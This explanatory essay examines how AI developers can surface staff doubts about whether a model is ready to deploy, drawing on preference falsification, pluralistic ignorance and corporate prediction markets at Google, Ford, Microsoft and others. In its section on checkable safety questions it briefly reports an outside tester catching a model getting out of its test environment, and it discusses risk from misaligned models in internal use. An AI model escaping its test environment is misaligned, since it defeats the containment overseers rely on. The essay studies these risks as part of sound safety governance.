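# Surfacing staff doubts about deployment readiness inside AI developers

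## Why doubts stay private, and how they can be drawn out

Companies that build large AI models decide several times a year whether a new one is ready for deployment. Deployment readiness means that the model and its safeguards are fit for a given use, inside the company or by the public, on the planned date. To judge this, companies rely on tests, written assessments and the judgement of the staff who trained and tested the model. Some of those staff may have private doubts, believing that the model is unsafe or its schedule unrealistic without telling the people who decide. Elicitation means asking people for their beliefs and giving them a reason, or a safe way, to answer truthfully. Companies, space agencies and nuclear operators have tried procedures for this, and AI developers have begun to.

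At an imaginary launch meeting on a Monday, ten people gather to approve a model due out on Thursday. Six of them think it isn't ready. An evaluator knows that the biology tests used an earlier version of the model and wonders how well the results apply to the final one. A security engineer expects the monitoring to be late. The other four have worries too, some of them vague. The slides show that the model passed every test. When the chair asks for objections and waits a few seconds, none of the six speaks, and the minutes record unanimous approval.

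### The path to release

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published document on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes the steps the company follows. Engineers train the model and save snapshots during training. Evaluators test several snapshots and the release candidates through automated tests, trials of how much the model helps a person with a dangerous task, and exercises by red teams, who are assigned to find failures. Outside organisations add their own assessments. Subject experts write up the findings, and the company asks for internal feedback. This material then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how the new model changes the company's latest risk report, its written assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models and the safeguards in place.

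Release often comes in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the launch of one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access.

A doubt can arise at any of these steps, but some make it more likely. Tests take time, so people often run them on a different version from the one the public gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's biology and chemistry red-teamers generally used an earlier snapshot without safeguards. The company considered that snapshot representative, but a tester might disagree. Outsiders face the same gap. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, based its observations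 of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and dated them to 23 September, 47 days before the release. Problems can also turn up late. Near the end of its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that could have led it to underrate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much. Late discoveries are awkward to raise because other teams have already planned around the release date.

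Developers use new models internally, on their own code and systems, well before the public sees them. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review (a check for harmful behaviour by the model itself) before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, treats catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as more likely to come from internal use than from outside use. If that is right, a staff poll just before public launch comes too late to inform the riskier release, which is the internal one.

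Staff judgement also counts for more than it used to. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests, so evaluators were left with noisy trends and with reports from internal users, which Anthropic called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". When a safety case relies on staff opinions of a model, it matters a good deal whether staff give those opinions honestly.

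### Why people who doubt keep quiet

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tried to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including their leaders. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Kuran attributed the surprise to preference falsification, in which social or career pressure leads people to state a public view that differs from their private one, the view they would give in a secret ballot.

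In his model a person with private view *x* picks the public view *y* that gives the highest value of

V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here R is the payoff in reputation, which grows with the number of people publicly on the same side, and N is the payoff in integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. When few people object, staying silent gives the higher R. Each person speaks up once visible opposition reaches a certain threshold, which is lowest for people with the strongest private views. In one of Kuran's numerical cases, nothing happens as long as people expect the opposition to stay below 20 per cent; once they expect more, it grows to 100 per cent. Some of those who join at the end privately preferred the old order, so the number of public objections can overstate private doubt as well as understate it.

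Kuran's model leaves out a person's stake in the result, because one citizen cannot decide the outcome of a revolution. But one engineer in a room of ten might decide whether a launch goes ahead, and an engineer who believes that has another reason to speak up. The model therefore fits best where staff think the launch date is fixed whatever they say.

Doubts also stay private because of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. In the launch meeting, six of the ten people have doubts. Three of the six think they are alone, and the other three each think one other person agrees with them, so the average guess is 1.5 doubters. Suppose each of the six would object if she believed that at least four people in the room, including herself, had doubts. None of them believes this, so nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as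 a sign that her guess was right.

One objection does not help much, because it raises the others' guesses of how many people have doubts to only two or three, and the objector stands alone. Three objections together would be enough, because each remaining doubter could add herself and count four. Collecting a slip of paper from each person and reading aloud the tally of six would also be enough, even though the tally does not change anyone's opinion of the model or the penalty for objecting.

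The best evidence comes from company boards. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) found that when a firm does badly, outside directors underestimate how far their fellow directors share their concerns, and so voice them less. The survey covered more than 200 midsized public corporations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which also describes the smaller board of a group campaigning for needle exchange in Denver. One outspoken member urged the group to break the law. The other eight were uncomfortable but sat through months of planning without saying so. When one of them, Mary Seawell, finally spoke, several others quickly agreed. The months of silence proved harmful, because the quarrel that followed started the organisation's decline and eventual end.

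People keep doubts private partly because they underestimate how many colleagues share them, and partly because they fear for their standing. In a paper on how boards decide, Malenko cites a 1989 survey in which 49 per cent of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand, in large part because they did not want to look uninformed. One director who had approved a controversial loan explained that "it's hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect". None of these people were AI engineers, so the percentages may not carry over, but the situation looks similar. Westphal and Bednar found that directors were most likely to underestimate shared doubts when they differed in background and had few friendships on the board, which could well describe a launch group drawn from research, security, legal and sales.

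Psychological safety describes a team rather than an individual. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Amy Edmondson (1999) defined it as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Here, that means a belief that raising problems will not be punished. She distinguished it from cohesion, since close-knit groups can be reluctant to disagree. In an earlier study, a nurse said that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

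Edmondson then surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture maker. Teams that felt safer reported more asking for help, discussing errors and seeking feedback, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Since the same people answered both sets of questions, that figure probably overstates the link. Managers outside the teams also rated each team's behavior, and the correlation with those ratings was 0.60, still high. A survey at one moment cannot show whether the safety or the behavior came first. Edmondson also expected people to speak up more when they thought their team could use what they said, but that belief explained nothing more once she accounted for psychological safety.

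These accounts differ on who will speak up at the launch meeting. In Kuran's model, it is most likely to be the person with the strongest doubts or the least to lose. If the problem is pluralistic ignorance, almost any of the six might speak once they learn how many others share their doubts. Edmondson's results suggest that it depends on who runs the meeting, because team members watch the leader closely and a defensive answer to one question can discourage the next. A secret ballot addresses the fear of being seen to object, and publishing the result corrects wrong guesses about what colleagues think, but neither makes it safer to approach an angry manager the following week.

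### "Is it safe?" and "Will it be ready?"

The security engineer in the imaginary meeting thinks that the monitoring will not be running by Thursday, and on Thursday everyone will know whether that was right. The evaluator's doubt, that the model may be dangerous, may never be tested. If the company launches and nothing terrible follows, that doesn't prove wrong a person who put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, and if the company delays, nobody learns what the launch would have brought.

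Experts with full access to a model also disagree about it. Anthropic reports that when three chemistry specialists rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with weapons, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero out of four. Later events may never show which of them was right. The company concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, and released it with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

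Developers can turn part of a safety question into one whose answer can be checked later. "Is it safe?" might become "Will anyone report a jailbreak of critical severity within 90 days of launch?" (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.) Or staff might forecast whether an outside tester will catch the model getting out of its test environment, as a partner did with Mythos 5.1. These questions are useful but narrow, since a model could do well on all of them and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to ask about. Questions about whether a model will be ready by a given date have another weakness, because a manager can meet the deadline by dropping a test from the definition of "ready". Whoever writes the question has to settle that definition before anyone answers.

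### Four instruments

Organisations have mostly used four kinds of instrument to learn what their staff believe.

| Instrument | What staff provide | A question that suits it | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast or prediction market | A probability, or a trade | Will the model launch by 1 March? | Needs an event that settles the answer |
| Poll | An answer to a question put to everyone, usually anonymously | Is this model safe to release? | Careless or tactical answers cost nothing |
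| Reporting channel | A specific concern, at a time the reporter chooses | What do the deciders not know? | An empty inbox has several explanations |
| Sign-off | A named approval or refusal | Do you approve this release? | The pressure falls on one known person |

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. A plain forecast asks for the probability directly, and a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to people who state what they believe. Polls need no event to settle them, so they are the natural choice for the safety question. James Westphal, who co-wrote the board study, suggests a more detailed version in which members anonymously write down the pros and cons of a plan and the leader reads them to the group.

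A reporting channel works only if staff choose to use it. Staff reported doubts outside the companies in November 2026, which suggests that those who distrust a channel may go elsewhere. Sign-off is recorded approval from a named person or body, and a release cannot go ahead without it. It can come with recorded dissent, an objection entered in the decision record under the objector's name, whether or not the objection stops the launch.

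The cases differ so much that comparing them requires a fixed set of tests. The first test is candour, meaning whether people gave their real view, including those with the most to lose by giving it. The second is accuracy. This is easy to check for forecasts by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a safety poll, one can only check whether the reasons people gave held up. The third test is whether respondents are protected. This takes more than leaving names off a form, because in a team of five a well-informed complaint can identify its author.

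A method for surfacing doubts has to resist manipulation by both supporters and opponents of a launch. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date can word a question to encourage a favorable answer, pressure a team, or buy prediction-market contracts to push up the price. An employee who dislikes the project can exaggerate a worry or answer twice. The last test is whether the result reached someone with the power to delay the launch while there was still time, and whether that person had to respond to it.

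### Going ahead over objections

A company can pass that last test and still overrule the objectors, and leaders have a serious case for sometimes doing so. Suppose that 50 people review a model, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of strongly objecting even to a sound one. If they judge independently, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A company that stopped for every objection would release almost nothing. It would also make each objection so disruptive to colleagues that people would hesitate to raise one.

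Delaying a release has drawbacks besides lost sales. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners because a model that finds security holes can help defenders close them. Discussion also takes time, and Edmondson notes that it may bring no benefit. But she thinks the risk of wasting time is small when a team faces change or uncertainty, as a team launching a new model surely does. A leader may also know something an objector doesn't, such as that another team has just finished a safeguard.

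All of this assumes that the leader has heard the objections. The chair of the imaginary meeting never weighed the six doubts, because the chair thought there were none. If one strong objection among 50 people is normal, 30 would be unusual enough to deserve attention, and so would a single objection from the only person who ran the relevant test. A leader who means to go ahead needs to know how many people object, how strongly and why, while the deployment date can still change.

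## Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Firm X

None of the six doubters at the imaginary launch meeting spoke up. With an internal prediction market, the security engineer could have bet that the launch would slip, and the chair would have seen the odds move without anyone objecting aloud.

### Turning a doubt into a price

Suppose the company offers a contract that pays one point if the model fails to launch on Thursday and nothing if it launches on time. If the price is 0.20, anyone who thinks the chance of a delay is above 20 per cent will want to buy, and people with lower estimates will want to sell. Trading slows when nobody thinks the price is wrong enough to be worth trading on, so the chair can read the price as the group's rough estimate of the chance of a delay.

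In a small market, the engineer may find nobody to trade with. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised the logarithmic market scoring rule to deal with this. A computer program, the market maker, always offers to trade, and it raises the price of whatever people buy. Let q₁ be the number of shares that traders hold in "the launch slips" and q₂ the number in "the launch is on time". The program keeps track of the quantity

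C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

where ln is the natural logarithm, and charges each buyer the amount by which her purchase raises C. The going price of a "slips" share is

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The company chooses b, the liquidity. The larger it is, the more a trader must spend to move the price.

Suppose b = 100 and the starting price is 20 per cent. The engineer thinks the launch has a 50 per cent chance of slipping, so she buys shares until the price reaches 50 per cent. She gets 100 × ln 4, or about 139 shares, for 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 47 points. If the launch slips, she receives about 139 points, a profit of about 92. Otherwise, she loses the 47 points she spent.

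Given what she believes, stopping at 50 per cent earns her 22 points on average. Stopping at 35 per cent would earn her about 18. Moving the price to 80 per cent would earn her nothing on average, because she thinks she would be equally likely to win or lose 139 points. She does best by setting the price at her own probability, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

A manager who dislikes the new price can push it back down to 20 per cent, but only by risking 92 points to win 47, and the engineer can then buy again at the lower price. The prospect of losing points deters the manager only if the points are worth something. The company also takes on risk, because its market maker could lose up to 161 points on this one contract. Hanson regards that loss as a fee for information. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he describes a future in which people who want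 an answer subsidise a market and traders look for the answer.

The chair cannot learn from the price why the engineer is worried. If the company launches on Thursday without the monitoring, she loses her points even though she was right about it, so a contract on the monitoring itself would serve her better. The evaluator has no contract to buy, because the outcome on Thursday will not settle the evaluator's doubt.

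### What the three companies set up

The most detailed evidence on company prediction markets comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), a study of Google, Ford and Firm X, an anonymous basic materials conglomerate. Bo Cowgill helped create Google's markets before he became an economist. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies Firm X as Koch Industries and describes how each company ran its markets.

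| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 people, chosen by hand |
| Main questions | Quarterly company goals | Weekly car sales; appeal of new features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |
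| Trading mechanism | Auction between traders | Logarithmic rule | Logarithmic rule |
| Rewards | $10,000 a quarter in raffle prizes | A few $100 gift certificates, by lottery | Publicity for the best traders |

Google's markets came closest to the questions considered at a launch meeting. In one, for example, traders bet on whether chat would launch within Gmail by the end of the quarter. The markets covered more than 60 per cent of the company's quarterly goals, and Google showed the prices on the home page of its internal website. It left out projects that were too secret for a market open to everyone. About a third of the markets were for fun, including one on the reviews of a Star Wars film. These seem to have helped the serious markets, because trading in the two kinds rose and fell together.

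Traders at Google used play money called Goobles, which turned into raffle tickets at the end of the quarter. Every Gooble bought the same chance of a prize, so nobody had a reason to take wild risks to finish first. Staff traded with one another in a continuous double auction, as on a stock exchange, where a buyer waits until a seller accepts her price. Some employees wrote trading robots that partly made up for missing buyers and sellers, and one robot took part in about half of all trades. Ford and Firm X instead used software from Inkling Markets, which ran on Hanson's logarithmic rule.

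Google opened its prediction market to all staff, but the traders were not representative of the company. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008), Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that traders were more likely to be programmers, had been at Google longer and worked nearer the centre of the main campus. Twelve per cent were on the company's poker mailing list, compared with 3 per cent of all staff. A similar market on a model release could easily miss the views of lawyers or policy staff.

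### Accuracy against the companies' own experts

The published abstract reports that the markets forecast better than experts at all three companies, reducing mean squared error by as much as 25 per cent. This measure averages the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so one large miss can count for more than several small ones.

The 25 per cent figure is for Ford's weekly sales forecasts, as the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* shows. Ford needs good sales forecasts to plan production, and it employs experts to make them. The comparison between the market and these experts covered six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, or only 78 pairs of forecasts. If the two had been equally accurate, a difference that large would still occur about one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

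The results from Google and Firm X are statistically firmer than Ford's, but the markets there were compared with weaker forecasts. Google asked a product manager to divide the possible results, such as the number of Gmail users, into ranges that seemed equally likely. Cowgill and Zitzewitz worked out the manager's middle forecast from those ranges and compared it with prices from the first day of trading. The market's error was 27 per cent lower than the manager's. In similar comparisons at Firm X, it was 8 and 9 per cent lower. These forecasts were probably weaker because a manager setting ranges for a prediction market has less reason to take care than a forecaster whose figures decide how many trucks Ford builds.

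None of these comparisons involved a deadline. They dealt with car sales, demand for Google's products and economic figures, so they don't show whether staff who bet on a launch date do better than the manager who set it. (Siemens and Microsoft ran markets on exactly that.)

The other way to check a market is by its calibration. Prices at Google and Firm X were reasonably well calibrated overall, as were those in Ford's sales markets, but prices in Ford's markets on new features were not. In the feature markets, staff bet on whether an idea such as an in-car vacuum would win enough support in a focus group. When staff were divided over a feature, its price implied a fair chance of success, but almost none of these features reached the required level of support.

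After two weeks, Ford changed the rules of the feature markets so that contracts paid out according to the final market price. Economists call this a beauty contest, because traders profit by guessing what other traders will guess. It is a poor design for drawing out private doubts. If each of the six people at the launch meeting believes that almost no one shares her doubts, she has an incentive to bet with the imagined majority.

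### Optimism at Google

Cowgill and colleagues found that Google's staff overpriced outcomes that were good for the company by about 10 percentage points. The bias was strongest where staff controlled the result, such as whether a project would finish on time or an office would open. Markets about demand for Google's products showed little bias. In markets with only two possible outcomes, the outcome that was better for Google traded at an average of 46 per cent and came true about 20 per cent of the time, counting each trade equally.

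That is a large error, and it comes from the questions most like a launch date. Even so, managers may have learned something from the prices. Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet 65 per cent of the time, so a price of 46 per cent was already below the official expectation.

New employees were especially optimistic. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they had not yet learned that company deadlines are often aspirational. Project members and their friends, who made about 10 per cent of the trades, also tended to be optimistic. They may have been overconfident or wanted to look good to management. Long-serving engineers at headquarters tended to take the other side of these trades and made money doing so.

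So the market depended on people outside the project team who knew enough to bet against the team and had less to lose, rather than on the team being frank. An AI developer may have few such people if it restricts a new model's test results to a small group. By contrast, Firm X's markets showed almost no bias, and they all concerned events outside the company, where no trader's own work was in question.

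The optimism at Google took the full two and a half years of the study to disappear. Experienced traders bet against it and profited, while people who kept losing tended to stop trading. Within a quarter, the bias shrank only from about 12 points in the first month to 7 in the third, and it grew when measured by the number of trades already made in a contract instead of by month. A company that opens its first market a month before a release should expect optimistic prices like Google's early ones.

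Where people sat also affected how they bet. Google's staff moved desks about every 90 days, which let Cowgill and colleagues compare each person's trades with those of past, present and future neighbours. People traded like those who sat near them, and less so the farther apart they sat on a floor. Colleagues on different floors of one building traded no more alike than colleagues in different cities. "Only 100 feet away, it's like a different city," Eric Zitzewitz told The Dartmouth (2008), a student newspaper. Future neighbours' trades had little in common, so the company was not just seating like-minded people together. Staff who moved began to trade like their new neighbours within about six weeks, according to IT Business' *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*.

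Forty traders who sit together therefore provide less information than forty independent forecasters. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging all forty forecasts then reduces the error only as much as averaging between four and five independent ones (40/(1 + 39 × 0.2)). Neighbours also share facts, and a market can spread those facts to other buildings. A company that wants to know what its testers think should still check that the bets don't all come from people who sit near each other.

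### When the staff own shares

The optimistic bias in Google's prediction markets was 4.4 percentage points larger on days after the company's share price rose by 2 per cent, a fairly ordinary move. A later analysis by Cowgill and Zitzewitz put the effect at 3 to 4 points. The effect vanished within a day or so. Good news about the business would have had a more lasting effect on the chance that a project finished on time, so the most likely explanation is a change in traders' mood.

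This matters for any company whose staff hold valuable equity. After a strong week for the shares, or a successful funding round at a private company, a launch market may look more favorable even though the model has not changed. The average price over several weeks is therefore a better guide than the price on the morning of the decision.

Owning shares can also discourage employees from betting on bad news. An engineer with $500,000 in company stock loses $5,000 if it falls by 1 per cent, while Google's prizes came to between $25 and $100 a quarter for each active trader. If she thinks a pessimistic market price might delay the launch or leak to investors, the raffle will not persuade her to bet honestly. But she could also have a reason to bet on delay, since that bet would pay out just when her shares fell and so insure her a little. With prizes this small, neither calculation is likely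 to affect bets much. The effect that appears in the Google data is the mood effect, which doesn't require traders to calculate anything.

Prediction markets also create a legal problem for a listed company, because if prices indicate that an important product will fail, any employee who sees them may know something that outside shareholders do not. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Hal Varian on Taking the Academic Approach to Business (Ep. 69)* (2019), Varian, Google's chief economist, said this was the trouble with the company's market. The forecasts Google most wanted were too sensitive to share with a crowd of employees. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as ad auction revenue.

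His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was not convinced. He pointed out that some countries have allowed or ignored insider trading, and companies there did not take up prediction markets either. Hanson had already argued in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) that the rules may discourage companies from trying new ways to gather information, and had considered how to change them. Both men could be right if the law keeps the best questions out of the market and something else keeps companies from using markets for the rest.

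### Two markets, few decisions

Executives did sometimes respond to Google's first market while it was running. For six quarters the company had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily against the hire. One of Google's leaders told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", to laughter. Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter. A forecast can change the decision it is about, and anyone who had bet on another failure lost. In 2011 Ford announced that it had dropped a bike carrier and the in-car vacuum from future models because of trading in its feature markets.

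The Dartmouth reported in 2008 that Google used the bets for planning and decisions. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could offer little evidence of such use beyond the story of the unfilled post. They had hoped to test whether markets changed project outcomes by randomly choosing which goals the markets would cover, but they worked out that even Google had too few goals to detect an effect of realistic size.

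Google's first market, Prophit, ended after its founders left and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, nobody really knew what to do with it. Google staff started a new market, Gleangen, in 2020, when the pandemic had made planning difficult. Any employee could propose a question. Many of the proposed questions had no clear way to be settled, so a team of moderators rewrote them. Winners received play money and a place on a leaderboard.

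*Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reported that by December 2021, more than 10,000 Google employees had made over 175,000 predictions on topics including COVID-19, engineering milestones and new technology. Like its predecessor, the market matched people who disagreed rather than using Hanson's rule. Forecasters with a good record could place larger bets, which gave them more influence over the price. Schwarz and Taylor checked the first 200 questions about probabilities and called the market "fairly accurate".

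The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no sign that executives paid much attention to the company's prediction market when making decisions. Staff used it most to guess when they would have to return to the office. Those bets were useful to the people placing them, but a market open to 10,000 people could not easily cover the confidential questions that executives faced. Nobody had arranged for a particular executive to act on its forecasts about other questions.

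### Why companies give markets up

When the study was published, Hanson objected to the claim that the markets had worked. In a comment reported by Information Transfer Economics (2015), he wrote that this depended on what one meant by "worked", since the companies had discontinued them. He thinks managers often do not want the information. When a project fails, its manager likes to say that no one could have foreseen it. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Heads In The Sand* that this excuse fails if a public record shows that colleagues had put the chance of failure at 70 or 80 per cent for months.

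A manager who does want a market faces another obstacle. Hanson writes in *Fail Faster*, on Overcoming Bias, that as long as few companies use prediction markets, proposing one for your own project suggests you can't get the truth about it in the usual ways. If most companies used them, refusing one would look like you were hiding something. Public opposition works similarly in Kuran's model.

Resistance can also come from below senior management. The economist Paul Rhode, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Wisdom of Rhode*, thinks that people throughout a company draw power from information that only they hold, and will not give it up easily. Senior executives might welcome a market that lets them bypass middle managers, and middle managers might oppose it for the same reason. In Marginal Revolution's *Why don’t more businesses use prediction markets?* (2006), Cowen worried that a market could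 hurt morale, because it turns many of its traders into losers and companies depend on people feeling that they are on the same side.

Cost is the first of the more mundane explanations. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, reviewed the evidence for a lending company and advised it not to set up an internal market. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the answer costs between $1,000 and $40,000. Yagudin and colleagues guessed that Google's first market cost $1.5 million in staff time, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. The raffle prizes over the same period cost about $100,000.

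Many forecasts are of limited value. A better sales forecast doesn't sell more cars, and a manager who learns that a project is late may already be doing everything possible to speed it up. Prices are less reliable when few people trade, and the questions that attract the most traders are often about outside events whose outcomes don't help anyone make a decision. Yagudin and colleagues add that a market could improve decisions by 20 per cent without anyone noticing, so the company drops it when the trial ends. They also say they are much surer that markets fail to catch on than of any explanation for it.

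Companies readily buy software that predicts staff turnover, sales or how long a project will take, and some of those predictions must embarrass managers too. This counts against Hanson, because a general dislike of forecasts can't explain why companies buy the software but not prediction markets. The work involved explains it better, since one more prediction from software takes almost no extra work, while one more from a market takes up the time of another group of employees. Still, managers may mind markets because a market can reveal that their own staff think a project will fail, which a vendor's sales forecast doesn't do.

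If companies' prediction markets close because of cost and limited use, they should close when their champion leaves, regardless of what their prices have shown. Google's first market ended that way, and one at Hewlett-Packard seems to have, too, when the company's collaboration with outside academics ended. If markets close because managers don't want the information, they should close soon after bad news. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management had a market closed or restricted after its prices indicated trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle.

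Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest both self-serving and innocent reasons for the closures. An executive may prefer that nobody can measure a project's quality until it is finished. But top management may also have known about the trouble already, in which case the market only discouraged staff, or may have feared creating inside information. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not name the companies, so others cannot check which reason applied. Four unnamed cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they do show that an accurate price can put the market itself at risk. A drop in staff time would not explain why the closures followed the bad news.

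## Schedule doubts at Siemens and Microsoft

Siemens Austria ran the earlier of the two best-known staff markets on a software deadline. Gerhard Ortner, of the Vienna University of Technology, described it in reports from the late 1990s. In their 2004 survey *Prediction Markets*, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz write that traders were sure a software project would be late, while the firm's usual planning tools still suggested that it could meet its deadline. Their one-sentence summary leaves out how many people traded, what they staked, how early the price turned and how many doubters it took to move it.

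The Microsoft case comes with much more detail, because the researcher who set up the market, Todd Proebsting, talked about it in public.

### A price that fell in minutes

In August 2004 a manager in Microsoft's testing organisation approached Proebsting after hearing him speak about prediction markets. The manager had spent months helping to build software for the company's own programmers, with a launch date in November. "I want to know when my team will finish writing the software," the manager told him, according to *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007).

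Proebsting offered six contracts for when the project would finish: before November, November, December, January, February, and later than February. Each trader got $50 to bet with. All six contracts opened at 16⅔ cents on the dollar because a dollar was split equally among them, not because anyone at Microsoft had estimated the project's chance of finishing on time.

At an event in December 2006, Proebsting described what happened next, as McCullagh (2006) reported in *Tech lessons learned from the wisdom of crowds*. The price of "before November" dropped to zero right away. Within two or three minutes, the November contract had fallen to 2.3 cents, or odds of about 42 to 1 against an on-time launch. The woman responsible for the schedule then tried to persuade her colleagues, and got the price up to about 3 cents, or 32 to 1.

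In July 2004, shortly before the manager approached him, Proebsting said in Time's *The End Of Management?* that if a market showed a team running late, executives could ask, "What does the market know that we don't know?" The director later came into Proebsting's office and asked, "What have you done?" Further investigation confirmed that the project was behind schedule and that nobody had told management. The software shipped in February, three months late.

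The two accounts differ on who traded. McCullagh says the traders were 25 members of the development team. Cherry also includes other developers, program managers from related teams and the programmers who were waiting to use the software. If Cherry is right, some of the pessimism may have come from people who had no part in the schedule and little to lose by doubting it. The 2.3-cent price would then be weaker evidence of what the team itself believed.

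The traders must have arrived already believing that November was out of reach, since two or three minutes is hardly long enough to learn anything from other people's trades. Combining knowledge spread across many people, the usual reason for recommending prediction markets, therefore can't have been the main cause of the price change. The traders also had a reason to hurry. In *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (Berg and Proebsting, 2009), the two Microsoft employees point out that opening every contract at the same price favours whoever trades first, which can be a useful incentive. Anyone who thought November was hopeless could profit by betting on the other months before colleagues did.

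An anonymous poll would probably have revealed the same doubt. Microsoft's market had one advantage over a poll because the scheduler could not keep the price up by persuasion alone. Anyone who bought November contracts to please her would lose the money in December.

General Electric ran a market without that protection in 2006. Its employees traded shares in one another's product ideas, and the winning idea received $50,000 in funding. Payouts depended on each share's average price over the last five days of trading, which made the market a beauty contest like Ford's. *Examining Trader Behavior in Idea Markets* (2009) describes how some employees sold all their other shares to buy shares in ideas they had proposed. Ideas that their proposers traded heavily tended to finish with higher prices. The quality of the ideas could partly explain this, but the market provided no way to check.

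### How much two successes can show

Software projects often run late, so a forecast of delay is fairly likely to be right. If seven in ten projects miss their dates, someone who always predicts delay will be right about two projects in a row 49 per cent of the time. The Microsoft forecast was valuable because it contradicted what management had heard and came about three months before the due date.

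A bigger problem is that companies can choose which stories to tell. If a company runs 20 schedule markets that predict no better than coin flips, half of them will point to a delay. If 70 per cent of projects run late, seven of those ten warnings will come true. The company could publicise those seven successes without mentioning the three false alarms or the seven delays its markets missed. INFORMS (2011), the association for operations research, observed that comparisons between company markets and other forecasting methods are rarely public.

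Companies have reasons to hide successful markets too. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a market at a video game company in which players did worse the closer they were to the top executives. The company wanted to stay anonymous, and Mat Fogarty, whose firm Crowdcast ran the market, said publicity "may undermine the credibility of their awesome management". The public record therefore probably lacks both markets that failed and markets that embarrassed somebody important, and it's hard to say which omission is larger.

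One failure did become public, at Xanadu, a software company building an early alternative to the World Wide Web. In 1990 its staff bet on whether they would deliver their product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. The betting started at around a 70 per cent chance that they would. Xanadu's parent company, Autodesk, withdrew its support in 1992, and Deng died in 1997 with the product still undelivered.

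Hanson's *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* gives only the opening price, so the traders may have become more pessimistic later. But the setup had obvious weaknesses. Everyone's stakes were displayed on the common room wall, and Hanson, who helped create the market, later conceded that the lack of anonymity may have been a mistake. In the comments on his post, a former employee said the active traders were all software developers who knew little about what was happening at the parent company. They may have judged the code well and still missed the event that ended the project.

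In the autumn of 2006, employees of the electronics retailer Best Buy traded on whether the company's first store in China would open on time that December. The price fell from $80 to between $40 and $50, The New York Times reported, and the store opened late, in January. A price near $50 still implied a roughly even chance of opening on time, so the fall was a warning rather than a confident forecast of delay.

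The Microsoft story is worth taking seriously mainly because the company ran more markets of the same kind. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) lists 12 schedule markets across six product groups. Berg calls them "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The outcome with the highest price usually happened, and when it didn't, the correct outcome was usually next to it.

If each of the 12 markets had six equally likely outcomes and "usually" means at least seven correct, blind guessing would match that record less than once in 700 tries. The near misses are less impressive, because a random guess among six outcomes lands on the right one or a neighbour about 44 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would be with the official date plus the average delay on past projects, but Microsoft couldn't make such comparisons properly. Berg says that there was too little data to score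 the markets and often no other forecast to compare them with. He also worked on the markets himself. The record he reports makes it likely that Microsoft's staff knew a good deal about their schedules, but it doesn't show how much better their forecasts were than a simple rule.

### What Microsoft did with the forecasts

Most groups that tried these markets found the experience interesting but then went back to their old methods. Berg reports that some schedule markets undermined management, and that in one extreme case somebody shut a market down early.

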